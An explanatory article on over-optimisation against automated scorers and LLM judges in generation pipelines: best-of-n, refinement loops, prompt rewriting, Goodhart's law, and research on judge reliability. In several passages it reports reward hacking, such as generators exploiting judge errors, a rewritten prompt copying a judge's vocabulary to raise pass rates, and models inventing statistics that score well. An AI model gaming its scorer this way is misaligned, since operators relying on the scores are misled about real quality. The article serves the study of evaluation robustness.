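# Over-optimisation against imperfect automated evaluators in iterative generation pipelines

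## What is over-optimisation against an automated scorer?

Over-optimisation occurs when a system keeps raising its score from an imperfect evaluator while the real quality of its output stalls or falls. Score and quality often rise together at first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the term for language models tuned against a model trained to predict human preferences. The same problem can arise in any pipeline that generates text, scores it automatically and acts on the result.

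### A summarising service

A hypothetical service summarises long reports for its subscribers. A language model drafts eight summaries of a report. A second language model compares each draft with the report, scores it between 0 and 1, and comments on it. The service keeps the highest-scoring draft, then has the first model revise it and the second model rescore it until the score reaches 0.85. It then publishes the summary without a person reading it first.

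The generator is the model that writes the text. The scorer is whatever produces the number used to decide which text is kept. It might be a simple word counter or a statistical model of people's preferences. When it is a language model, as here, it is usually called a judge. The gate is the rule that blocks any text scoring below 0.85.

True quality is how well the summary does what the operator wants, such as being accurate and covering the main findings. The service never observes it, because someone would have to assess the summary carefully against the report or check it against a known answer. Optimisation pressure is how hard the service searches for a high score, and it increases with every extra draft or round of revision.

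*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), published on OpenAI's developer site, gives a similar working recipe. It builds a summariser for sections of a pharmaceutical filing and grades each summary with four scorers. One checks for exact chemical names, one penalises departures from 100 words, one measures similarity to the source text, and the last is a judge with a pass mark of 0.85. When a summary fails, another model rewrites the summariser's instructions and the summariser tries again, up to three times per section. A summary passes if three of the four scorers pass it or if the average score reaches 0.85, so one that omits half the chemical names can still pass. Kwatra and colleagues present this as a simplified example and advise adding alerts to a human.

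### Why operators automate the scoring

Careful human assessment is slow and expensive. *Artificial Authority*, a review of automated judges in healthcare, describes an evaluation by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge took 22 seconds to score a summary of patient records and physicians took around ten minutes. The judge's scores agreed strongly with the physicians'. At those speeds, a pipeline that needs a dozen scores per report would wait under five minutes for a judge or about two hours for a physician.

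The judge is not always less accurate than human annotators, either. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb, 2025) compared the two on 522 customer support cases, using an expert auditor's labels as the standard. The judge worked about 15 times faster and did better on most measures. It agreed with the auditor on whether a summary was truthful in 93.5% of cases, compared with 92.9% for the annotators. That difference is tiny, and the gain in speed is more persuasive.

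### Four ways to optimise

The summarising service starts with best-of-n, with n set to eight. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines this as drawing n independent outputs from the generator, ranking them by score and returning the top one. The generator does not change, so the winning summary is one it would sometimes have written anyway. Selection only changes how likely that summary is to reach a reader.

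*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a refinement loop on college application essays. A judge graded an essay against a written rubric and commented on it, an author model rewrote the essay using the grades and comments, and the new version went back to the judge, for five rounds. The same underlying model served as both judge and author. With the weaker of the two models tested, the judge's scores stayed high while human ratings fell in the last round. The model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets, stayed the same throughout, and only the author model's input changed, through the previous draft, the score and the feedback.

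An operator can also rewrite the generator's standing prompt, as the OpenAI recipe does. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes this from ordinary refinement because the new instructions carry over to later inputs. A bad instruction can therefore affect every later report, rather than just the one summary that a bad revision would spoil. People can read a prompt, compare versions and restore an old one, but they can't fully judge a change by reading it, since a single line can alter the output a great deal.

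The remaining method is to train the generator on the scores, which changes its weights. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common sources for those scores: a model of human preferences, an AI judge, and a mechanical verifier such as a set of software tests. Training can lead the generator to often produce a kind of text that it almost never produced before. The changed weights are also much harder for the operator to inspect than a paragraph of instructions.

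| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Where a scoring exploit can persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Which draft survives | Generator, prompt and scorer | In the selected text |
| Refinement loop | The draft and the feedback on it | Weights, standing prompt and scorer | In that text and its later revisions |
| Prompt rewriting | Standing instructions, examples or memory | Weights and scorer | In every text written with the new prompt |
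| Training on scores | The generator's weights | Scorer, unless the operator updates it | In the model, across prompts and inputs |

Real systems mix these methods, and operators sometimes also revise the scorer. Wahi treats scorer revision separately because it changes the target for the next round of optimisation.

### How far the output has moved

The usual measure of how far optimisation has shifted a generator's output is KL distance, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each text that the optimised system produces has some probability under that system and some probability under the original generator. KL distance is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over everything the optimised system produces. If nothing has changed, KL distance is zero.

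Beirami and colleagues give a small example that fits the summarising service. Suppose the generator writes only two summaries, one with a table and one without, each half the time, and the judge always scores the one with the table higher. With eight drafts, the plain summary is selected only if all eight are plain, which happens once in 256 attempts. The version with the table therefore rises from 50% of the output to 99.6%, and the KL distance is about 0.67, using natural logarithms. Further drafts barely increase the distance, because it would be only log 2, or about 0.69, even if the version with the table were always selected.

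Real summaries come in countless versions. For these, researchers commonly use the formula

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives about 1.2 for eight drafts and 5.9 for a thousand. Much of the literature treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, and that it comes close to the truth when the generator is unlikely to write the same text twice among the n drafts. The distance grows slowly, while the number of drafts to pay for grows in direct proportion to n.

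In training, KL distance often acts as a brake. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new generator} \,\|\, \text{original generator})$$

The first term is the average score, and the second is the KL distance multiplied by a number β that the operator chooses. The larger β is, the more a change in the generator must raise the average score to be worthwhile.

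However, KL distance is a poor guide to danger, which depends on whether the generator moves towards the scorer's mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, used far more KL distance than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they warn against using it to compare methods. Wahi gives an example with three equally common, worthless outputs, where the scorer wrongly gives full marks to the second and nothing to the others. If the generator shifts to produce the first output 70% of the time, the KL distance is 0.28, but the undeserved average score drops from 0.33 to 0.15. If the second output instead rises from 33% to 40%, the KL distance is only 0.013, but the undeserved score increases.

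### Error, over-optimisation and reward hacking

Errors in a scorer do not by themselves amount to over-optimisation, and whether an error matters depends on how the pipeline uses the score. Wahi points out that if a judge adds 0.1 to every summary's score, the ranking is the same as under a perfect scorer, so best-of-n picks the same draft. But a gate with a threshold of 0.85 would then admit summaries that deserve 0.75.

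Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts can turn a rare error into a frequent one. Suppose the judge gives top marks to any summary with a confident, invented statistic, and the generator writes one of these in every fifty drafts. A service that publishes its first draft makes the mistake 2% of the time. If it generates eight drafts and publishes the top scorer, the rate rises to about 15%, because a single draft with an invented statistic is enough to win. The generator and judge are unchanged, but selection has concentrated the judge's errors in the published text. Selection also discards some poor drafts, so a moderate amount can still be worthwhile. Over-optimisation begins when more searching raises the score without raising true quality.

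Suppose the operator trains the generator on this judge's scores. Drafts with invented statistics score well, so training makes them more common, until most first drafts contain at least one such statistic. The generator will then keep inventing them even if the service stops selecting among drafts. This is the clearest form of reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better. Reward hacking requires no intention to deceive, because it can result from keeping whatever scores well. Wahi reports that, in a production system, a rewritten prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and precision in identifying defects did not improve.

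The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Wang and colleagues list "reward overoptimization" as a near-synonym for reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation narrowly, as the regime in which a higher score strictly lowers true reward, while Pan and colleagues also count cases where quality merely stagnates. The broader definition suits a publisher better, because a pipeline that spends money raising the score without improving the summaries has already gone wrong. Keeping the terms distinct also helps in choosing a fix. Cutting eight drafts to two would reduce the concentration of errors, but it would do little to correct a generator that has learned to invent statistics.

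### Goodhart's law

The general principle comes from monetary policy. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Charles Goodhart (1997) recalls that in 1970 he and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. It seemed to hold for both a broad and a narrow measure of money. The Bank preferred the broad measure as its main guide and used the finding to argue for lifting direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money but still held for narrow money.

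Goodhart noticed that something similar had happened in most developed countries, and that the measure the central bank had chosen almost always failed worst. For a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, he wrote in what he calls a "jocular footnote" that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. The wording most people now know, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, dates from writing on accountability in the 1990s.

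Goodhart's own explanation was that banks had changed their behaviour by competing for deposits under the new rules. A best-of-eight search breaks the link between score and quality in a comparable way, even though nobody changes their behaviour, because it selects texts by score. The ordinary drafts an operator uses to test a judge have not been selected this way. When only the drafts the judge rated highest are published, they include a disproportionate share of those it overrated.

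In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz makes this argument about search and question-answering systems. Researchers check a judge against human assessors on the output of existing systems, and good agreement encourages developers to build similar judges into new systems to rank documents or filter training data. Dietz accepts that this improves the systems, as human assessors have confirmed. The problem arises when the same kind of judge also evaluates the new systems, because the earlier check covered systems that did not contain it. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a standard search formula, and then finding that BM25 has a perfect score.

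The paper is a short position piece with no new experiment, but its argument also applies to the summarising service. If the judge gives a randomly drawn draft 0.91, that is some evidence that the draft is good. The same score is weaker evidence for a published summary, because the service chose and revised that summary to get a high score.

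## Why does picking the highest score favour the scorer's mistakes?

When the pipeline publishes the highest-scoring draft, some kinds of judging error only exaggerate how good that draft is, while others mean that generating more drafts eventually makes the published summary worse.

### Random noise inflates the score

Suppose the judge's score equals a draft's true quality plus a random error unrelated to that quality. Quality and error both follow normal distributions, or bell curves, and the average draft's quality is 0. The spread, or standard deviation, measures how widely values vary around their average. It is 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error.

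The scores then follow a normal distribution too, with a spread of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 spreads above the mean, so the best of 100 drafts scores about 2.80. To find what that draft is really worth, take a formula that Gao and colleagues prove. When the averages are zero, it reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

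Variance is the spread squared, so the fraction here is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The winner is worth about 2.24, and the other 0.56 of its score is scoring error in its favour. A draft can come top because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, and the winner among many drafts has usually benefited from both. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

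| Drafts | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

Both the inflation and the quality of the chosen draft grow with the number of drafts. The noise lowers that quality, since a perfect judge would have found a draft worth 2.51 among the same hundred, but it never makes a larger search harmful. Even if the error had a spread of 2, twice that of quality, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts would score 5.6 and be worth 1.12, which is still much better than a random draft.

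Noise of this kind therefore can't explain why quality sometimes falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues make the same point about the fall in quality they measured.

### When wrong answers have the wider spread

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the fall for questions whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Best-of-n picks a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct draft beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. As the number of drafts grows, the result depends less on the typical scores of the two groups and more on their upper tails, the few highest-scoring drafts in each.

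Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution. Correct answers have mean μ_c and spread σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and spread σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly the mean plus the spread times √(2 log n). The mean contributes the same amount however many drafts there are, but the contribution of the spread keeps growing. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, correct answers tend to win small contests and wrong answers eventually win large ones. The two maxima draw level when

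$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}$$

Solving for n gives the crossover:

$$n^* = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\text{gap between the means}}{\text{gap between the spreads}}$$

With a mean gap of 1 and spreads of 1.0 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the danger point n* is about 259 drafts. If the wrong answers' spread is 1.5 instead, n* drops to about 7, so a modest change in the scorer can greatly lower the danger point.

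The other combinations of mean and spread give different patterns:

| Group with the higher mean | Group with the wider spread | Accuracy as drafts increase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Keeps rising |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then recovers |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps falling |

The formula for n* is a leading-order estimate. It leaves out the share of drafts that are correct and treats each group's highest score as fixed, although that score varies between batches of drafts. Yano and colleagues say that n* is not the exact optimum, but it closely matched the peak in their simulations.

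n* can also be far from the best number of drafts. Suppose half of all drafts are correct in the example with spreads of 1.0 and 1.3. Calculated directly, accuracy rises from 50% with one draft to about 71% with fifteen, then falls to roughly 64% at n* = 259, though it takes several thousand drafts to fall below 50%. An operator who aimed for n* would generate about seventeen times too many drafts and get worse answers.

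The peak comes early because, past a certain point, a higher score makes a draft less likely to be correct, and this starts well before most drafts at that score are wrong. If wrong answers average 0 and correct ones average 1, a draft scoring 2.4 has a 73% chance of being correct, while a draft scoring 5 has only about a 42% chance. The top score among fifteen drafts is usually near 2.4, and among thousands it is near 5.

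### The general condition for a rise and fall

Khalaf and colleagues describe the same problem without assuming normal distributions or a clean division into correct and incorrect. Imagine ranking everything the generator might write by its score, from the lowest at u = 0 to the highest at u = 1. Let q(u) be the average true quality of texts at rank u. The average quality of the best-of-n winner is then

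$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The term n uⁿ⁻¹ is the weight that selection gives to each rank. With one draft, every rank gets equal weight. As n grows, the weight concentrates near the top. The winner's average quality can therefore rise and then fall as n grows if q rises with the score among low-scoring texts but falls among the highest-scoring ones.

The range of top scores where the scorer is wrong can be small. Suppose scores are reliable except in the top 5%, where higher scores go with lower quality. A single draft has a 5% chance of landing in that range, but the highest-scoring of eight drafts has a 34% chance, and the highest-scoring of fifty has a 92% chance. Khalaf and colleagues built a scorer with this kind of fault, using 60,000 responses to one prompt, and found that true quality rose and then fell as they picked from more responses.

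A sample of ordinary drafts used to check the summarising service's judge will contain very few from the top 5%. The judge can therefore look accurate overall even if it tends to give worse drafts higher scores among those the service publishes.

### Rare but very large errors

Independent errors can also lower quality if they are occasionally huge. Suppose quality again has an average of 0 and a spread of 1. A judge scores every draft perfectly, except that a fault adds 10 points to one draft in every thousand, regardless of quality. A faulty score then beats any correct one.

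The winning draft's quality is about 1.5 with ten drafts and about 2.3 with a hundred, but only about 0.9 with 2,000. A batch of 2,000 has an 86% chance of containing at least one draft with a faulty score, and that draft wins even though it is usually mediocre. If the service generates far more drafts, each batch contains many whose scores are wrong by the same amount. The best of those drafts wins, so quality starts to recover.

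A theorem in the paper by Khalaf and colleagues states that, for any bounded measure of true quality, the winner's average quality can change direction at most once as n increases. In this example it rises, falls and rises again, and would still do so if quality were capped at some extreme value. The theorem needs a further condition, such as q having only one peak or one dip. The normal distributions in the previous table meet that condition, but an operator can't assume that a real judge does. Quality may therefore recover after it starts to fall, or drop after rising steadily over the first hundred drafts.

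In the example, quality recovers because every error is the same size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that can be arbitrarily large. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, that probability shrinks much faster.

When an operator accepts only texts whose score exceeds a threshold, and keeps raising that threshold, the effect on quality depends on how quality and the scorer's error are distributed. Assuming the two are independent, if the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the accepted texts eventually returns to that of an ordinary draft. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, that average grows without bound.

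The difference arises because, with heavy-tailed error, a very high total most likely comes from a single enormous error on a text of ordinary quality. With light-tailed error, enormous errors are so rare that a text needs real quality as well to score that high. The "catastrophe" in the title means that selection loses all its benefit. Accepted texts would be worse than an average draft only if high errors tended to occur with low quality, which can't happen when error and quality are independent.

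Heavy tails also undermine KL distance as a safety limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed scores, a generator can reach an average score as high as you like while moving almost no KL distance from the original. It only has to produce texts with extremely high scores slightly more often, which raises the average a lot but barely changes its overall output.

They then checked whether real scorers behave this way. They scored 16,000 outputs from a chat model with one scorer, and 30,000 strings of random tokens (fragments of text) with that scorer and a smaller one. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on the random strings. They also searched directly for strings with extreme scores and found none high enough to cause the catastrophe. These results are reassuring but limited, because a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error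 without proving it, and the researchers doubt that errors in practice are independent of quality.

A judge that scores between 0 and 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, because no error can exceed 1. But if good and bad summaries can both score 1, generating more drafts will give the summarising service more summaries with top marks, and the service can't use the score to tell the good ones from the bad.

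### Pass-or-fail checks have a ceiling

A check that only passes or fails a text takes this to the extreme. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, study pipelines that keep generating answers until one passes. Suppose that, on a particular task, 30% of drafts are correct and always pass, while 10% are wrong but pass anyway. Whichever attempt finally passes, it has a 75% chance of being correct. In general, the probability is

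$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{wrong but passes})}$$

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so a passing answer is no more trustworthy after many attempts than after a few, although more attempts make it more likely that the pipeline will find one.

To measure this ceiling, Stroebl and colleagues used two collections of programming problems, each with a basic set of tests and a much more thorough one. Programs were accepted if they passed the basic tests, and the thorough tests showed whether the accepted programs really worked. In one problem, a program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One model's solution converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the basic tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the thorough ones.

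A larger share of the weaker models' programs passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones. For some of these models, even programs that passed the basic tests were less likely to be correct than a single, unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. No number of further attempts could close that gap. The effect came largely from the problems with poor basic tests, so better tests would help more than extra attempts.

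The proportion of accepted programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts allowed, even though each attempt at a given task has the same chance of success. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Models solve the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

Allowing more attempts can sharply increase the number of wrong answers accepted, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a service has 100 tasks and accepts the first draft that passes its automated check. Correct drafts always pass. On 50 easy tasks, each draft has a 90% chance of being correct, and wrong drafts never pass. On 50 hard tasks, each draft has a 5% chance of being correct and a 10% chance of being wrong but passing. With one attempt per task, the service accepts on average 47.5 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. With unlimited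 attempts, it accepts about 67 correct answers and 33 wrong ones.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a mistake. If there is no penalty, unlimited attempts are better. If each correct answer adds 1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 4, a single attempt per task scores 27.5, while unlimited attempts score about −67. Stroebl and colleagues tried this ratio on the programming problems with four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four, even assuming computing was free. At a high enough penalty, the best option was not to attempt the task at all.

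The exact limits may not carry over to other kinds of text, and for some models the share of wrong answers grew only slowly. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any gate that sometimes passes bad work. So in the summarising service, a summary that clears the 0.85 gate on the ninth independent attempt deserves more suspicion than one that clears it on the first, even if their scores are the same.

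### Measuring the rise and fall

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how quality changes under heavy optimisation. They needed far more quality judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large scorer trained on human preferences as a stand-in and called it the "gold" scorer. It labelled the better response in each pair. They trained smaller scorers on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised against the smaller scorers, and used the gold scorer to check how quality changed.

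The gold scorer had 6 billion weights, and the smaller scorers had between 3 million and 3 billion. Most experiments used a generator with 1.2 billion weights. These models are small and old by today's standards, but the design allowed a search over as many as 60,000 drafts for each prompt.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten drafts, the small scorer's top pick was "A sponge", which got 0.23 from the small scorer and 0.48 from the gold scorer. With a hundred drafts, an answer about a tornado won with 0.90 from the small scorer, but the gold scorer gave it −0.34. With 30,000 drafts, an answer about a pothole won, and the gold scorer gave it 0.55.

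Individual prompts like this one give erratic results, and the pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts. The gold scorer also makes mistakes, such as rating the pothole above the sponge in this riddle. This is a weakness of the design, because the experiment measures how far a small scorer departs from a large one, not how far either departs from what people want.

On average, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to it for each method of optimisation, where d is the square root of the KL distance from the original generator:

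$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here R is the gain in gold score, and RL stands for reinforcement learning. α and β depend on the scorer and the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation later reduces it. The second curve doesn't apply very near d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

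Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| Method | Distance d at the peak | Gain in gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α / 2β | α² / 4β |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β exp(α/β − 1) |

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues converted the number of drafts into KL distance with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. If, for example, the peak is at d = 2, the KL distance there is 4, which corresponds to about 148 drafts. The curve returns to zero at twice that value of d, a KL distance of 16, which corresponds to about 24 million drafts. So best-of-n may pass its peak at a practical number of drafts, but losing the entire gain takes an enormous number. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is an upper bound, so the true distances may be smaller.

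Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 drafts, before they ran the experiment with 60,000. The curve predicted the new results well.

Larger scorers were safer to optimise against. As scorer size increased, β fell smoothly, so the gold score reached a higher peak. More training data also generally helped, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Weak evidence suggested that two scorers with equal accuracy on unseen comparisons would be equally safe to optimise against, even if one was accurate because of its size and the other because of its training data.

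A generator with 6 billion weights produced better text from the start than the one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between the two scorers was about the same. A publisher who upgrades the generator and keeps the old judge should therefore expect better summaries, but should not expect to be able to optimise further against that judge before the gold score falls.

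Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to drafts unlike those in the scorer's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, a scorer may learn to reward length. Picking the highest-scoring draft from a large batch then favours extremely long answers, where extra length no longer helps. Unlike random noise, this error has a consistent direction, and a larger search finds more extreme examples of it.

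### Results with newer scorers

More recent experiments avoid relying on a gold scorer by using questions with known answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) generated up to 512 answers per question with a small Llama model and used a scorer trained on human preferences to pick one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On harder mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 17.3% to 1.7%.

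The scorer seems to have rewarded step-by-step working even when it was wrong. On a problem about how much laundry three people did, its top-ranked answer out of 1,000 set out the working in numbered steps but halved the wrong person's total, giving 50 pounds instead of 100. On a different problem, it ranked a short, correct answer 976th. The laundry answer also ignored the required format, so part of the measured fall may reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

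Yano and colleagues found more encouraging results overall. They tested six scorers on many mathematics and programming problems, each with 10,000 answers written by various models. With one of the smaller scorers, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% with 32 drafts to 37.3% with 8,192.

This is surprising, because the conditions for an eventual fall were common. In about 71% of the cases examined, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the wider spread. A likely explanation is that reaching the crossover often takes more candidates than is practical to generate. For one scorer on GSM8K, the published means and spreads give an n* of about 22, while for another scorer on the same answers they give an n* with 17 digits. These figures pool many problems, and the scores are not exactly normal, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude. Still, they show that two scorers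 can both meet the conditions for an eventual fall when only one poses a practical risk.

Scorer size may help explain why the two studies differ. Yu and colleagues also saw a fall on GSM8K with two Skywork scorers of about 0.6 and 1 billion weights, while Yano and colleagues report rising overall accuracy with Skywork scorers of between 1.7 and 8 billion. This fits the earlier finding that larger scorers withstand more optimisation, but the studies used different generators and problems, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

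The steady rise in overall accuracy also hid severe failures on some problems. Yano and colleagues separately examined the problems where choosing from more drafts eventually lowered accuracy. With the same small scorer, accuracy on these problems rose from 15.8% with 32 drafts to 16.3% with 256, then fell to 3.7% with 8,192. Some decline was guaranteed because they selected problems where accuracy fell, but its size is still striking.

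## How can a judge agree with people and still choose badly?

To validate a judge, an operator usually has people rate a sample of texts, scores the same texts with the judge, and measures the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line match and 0 for no linear relationship. A judge can pass this check by giving higher scores to summaries of reports that are easy to summarise well. It can still fail at best-of-n, which depends entirely on identifying the best of, say, eight summaries of the same report.

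### Differences between prompts and within them

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example of four drafts for one prompt, worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the draft worth 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same score, the pipeline picks at random and gets 0.74 on average.

Suppose a harder prompt also has four drafts, each worth 0.4 less than its counterpart. The judge gives 0.8 to every draft for the easy prompt and 0.4 to every draft for the hard one. Across all eight drafts, the correlation between score and quality is 0.91, but the scores don't help choose a draft for either prompt.

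Landesberg tested how much this matters in practice, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation across all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation within a prompt | 0.27 |
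| Pairs of answers with the same score | 66.5% |
| Prompts where the judge picked the best answer | 31.6% (25% by chance) |
| Share of the attainable gain recovered | 21.0% |

The correlation within a prompt comes from subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and correlating what is left. The last row uses the average quality of the answers that each way of choosing would select:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's pick} - \text{random pick}}{\text{best answer} - \text{random pick}}$$

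In the four-draft example, a recovery of 21% would mean an average quality of about 0.78, compared with 0.74 for a random pick and 0.90 for the best draft.

Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts. The within-prompt correlation has a weight of √(0.19 × 0.26), or about 0.22, and contributes only 0.06 of the overall 0.47. With the same split of variation, a judge that ordered each prompt's answers at random could still reach 0.41. A judge that tracked quality perfectly within every prompt, but did not track differences between prompts, would reach only 0.22. An operator who compared these two judges by overall correlation would therefore choose the first, even though it is useless for picking the best answer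 to a prompt.

Easy comparisons can make a judge look even better. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four answers. Recalibrating the judge's scores to match the reference scale doesn't improve its choices either, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

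The reference scores only approximate true quality, so part of the shortfall could be their error rather than the judge's. The share of the gain recovered also varied widely between judges. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the gain, while Llama 3.3 70B recovered 18.6%. All five judges in this comparison had a higher correlation overall than within prompts.

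A small pilot resembled the summarising service more closely because one generator wrote all four answers. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini and the reference was GPT-5.2. The overall correlation was a respectable 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot used just 24 prompts, so the exact recovery figure is unreliable.

### Comparing drafts in pairs

One way to avoid ties is to show the judge two drafts and ask which is better. When Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where single scores had tied but the reference favoured one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its single scores did not show.

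However, these figures are for a choice between two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately poor one. In a stricter test, Landesberg compared every pair among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the gain when it scored each answer separately, but only 12.3% when it compared pairs. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with pairs, though on just 40 prompts. The pairwise method used at least about twice as many tokens.

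The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of drafts. Eight drafts need eight single scores but 28 comparisons to cover every pair. Comparisons also can't replace the 0.85 gate, because the preferred summary may still be bad. A publisher could reasonably use pairwise judging to choose between two finalists, but would need to test it before using it on a larger batch.

### Four kinds of judging error

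The effect of a harder search depends on the kind of error the judge makes:

| Error | Effect of a harder search | Does averaging repeated scores help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Inflates the winning score and makes the choice less accurate | Yes |
| Coarse scale | Leaves more drafts tied at the top | Sometimes, if the repeated scores differ |
| Consistent bias | Favours drafts with more of whatever the judge overrates | No |
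| Shared error | Favours mistakes that other judges also miss | No |

### Random noise

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly scored the same answers with two small OpenAI models. Random variation between runs accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. On a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, GPT-4o-mini's reliability was 0.58 and the newer GPT-4.1-mini's was 0.77.

Many judges are now much steadier. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models released up to April 2026. Repeat tests on 16 of them gave an average reliability of 0.943 on one set of questions and 0.911 on a harder set. The tests used temperature 0, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in a model's output, so some of the improvement comes from that setting. Some noise remains on long tasks. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal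 Large Language Models* (2026), repeated grading of the same exams gave a student the same total out of 40 in 67.5% of pairs of runs.

A judge can give the same verdict repeatedly and still have poor grounds for it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) found that GPT-4o judges rarely changed a verdict when simply asked again, but reversed 49% of verdicts when a follow-up message argued for the other answer.

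### Coarse scales

In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, scored 15,406 answers with three judges and found that a 0–100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. With a pass-or-fail verdict, two or more answers tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts. These figures depended on the scoring format and hardly at all on the judge, so a newer model may not fix the problem.

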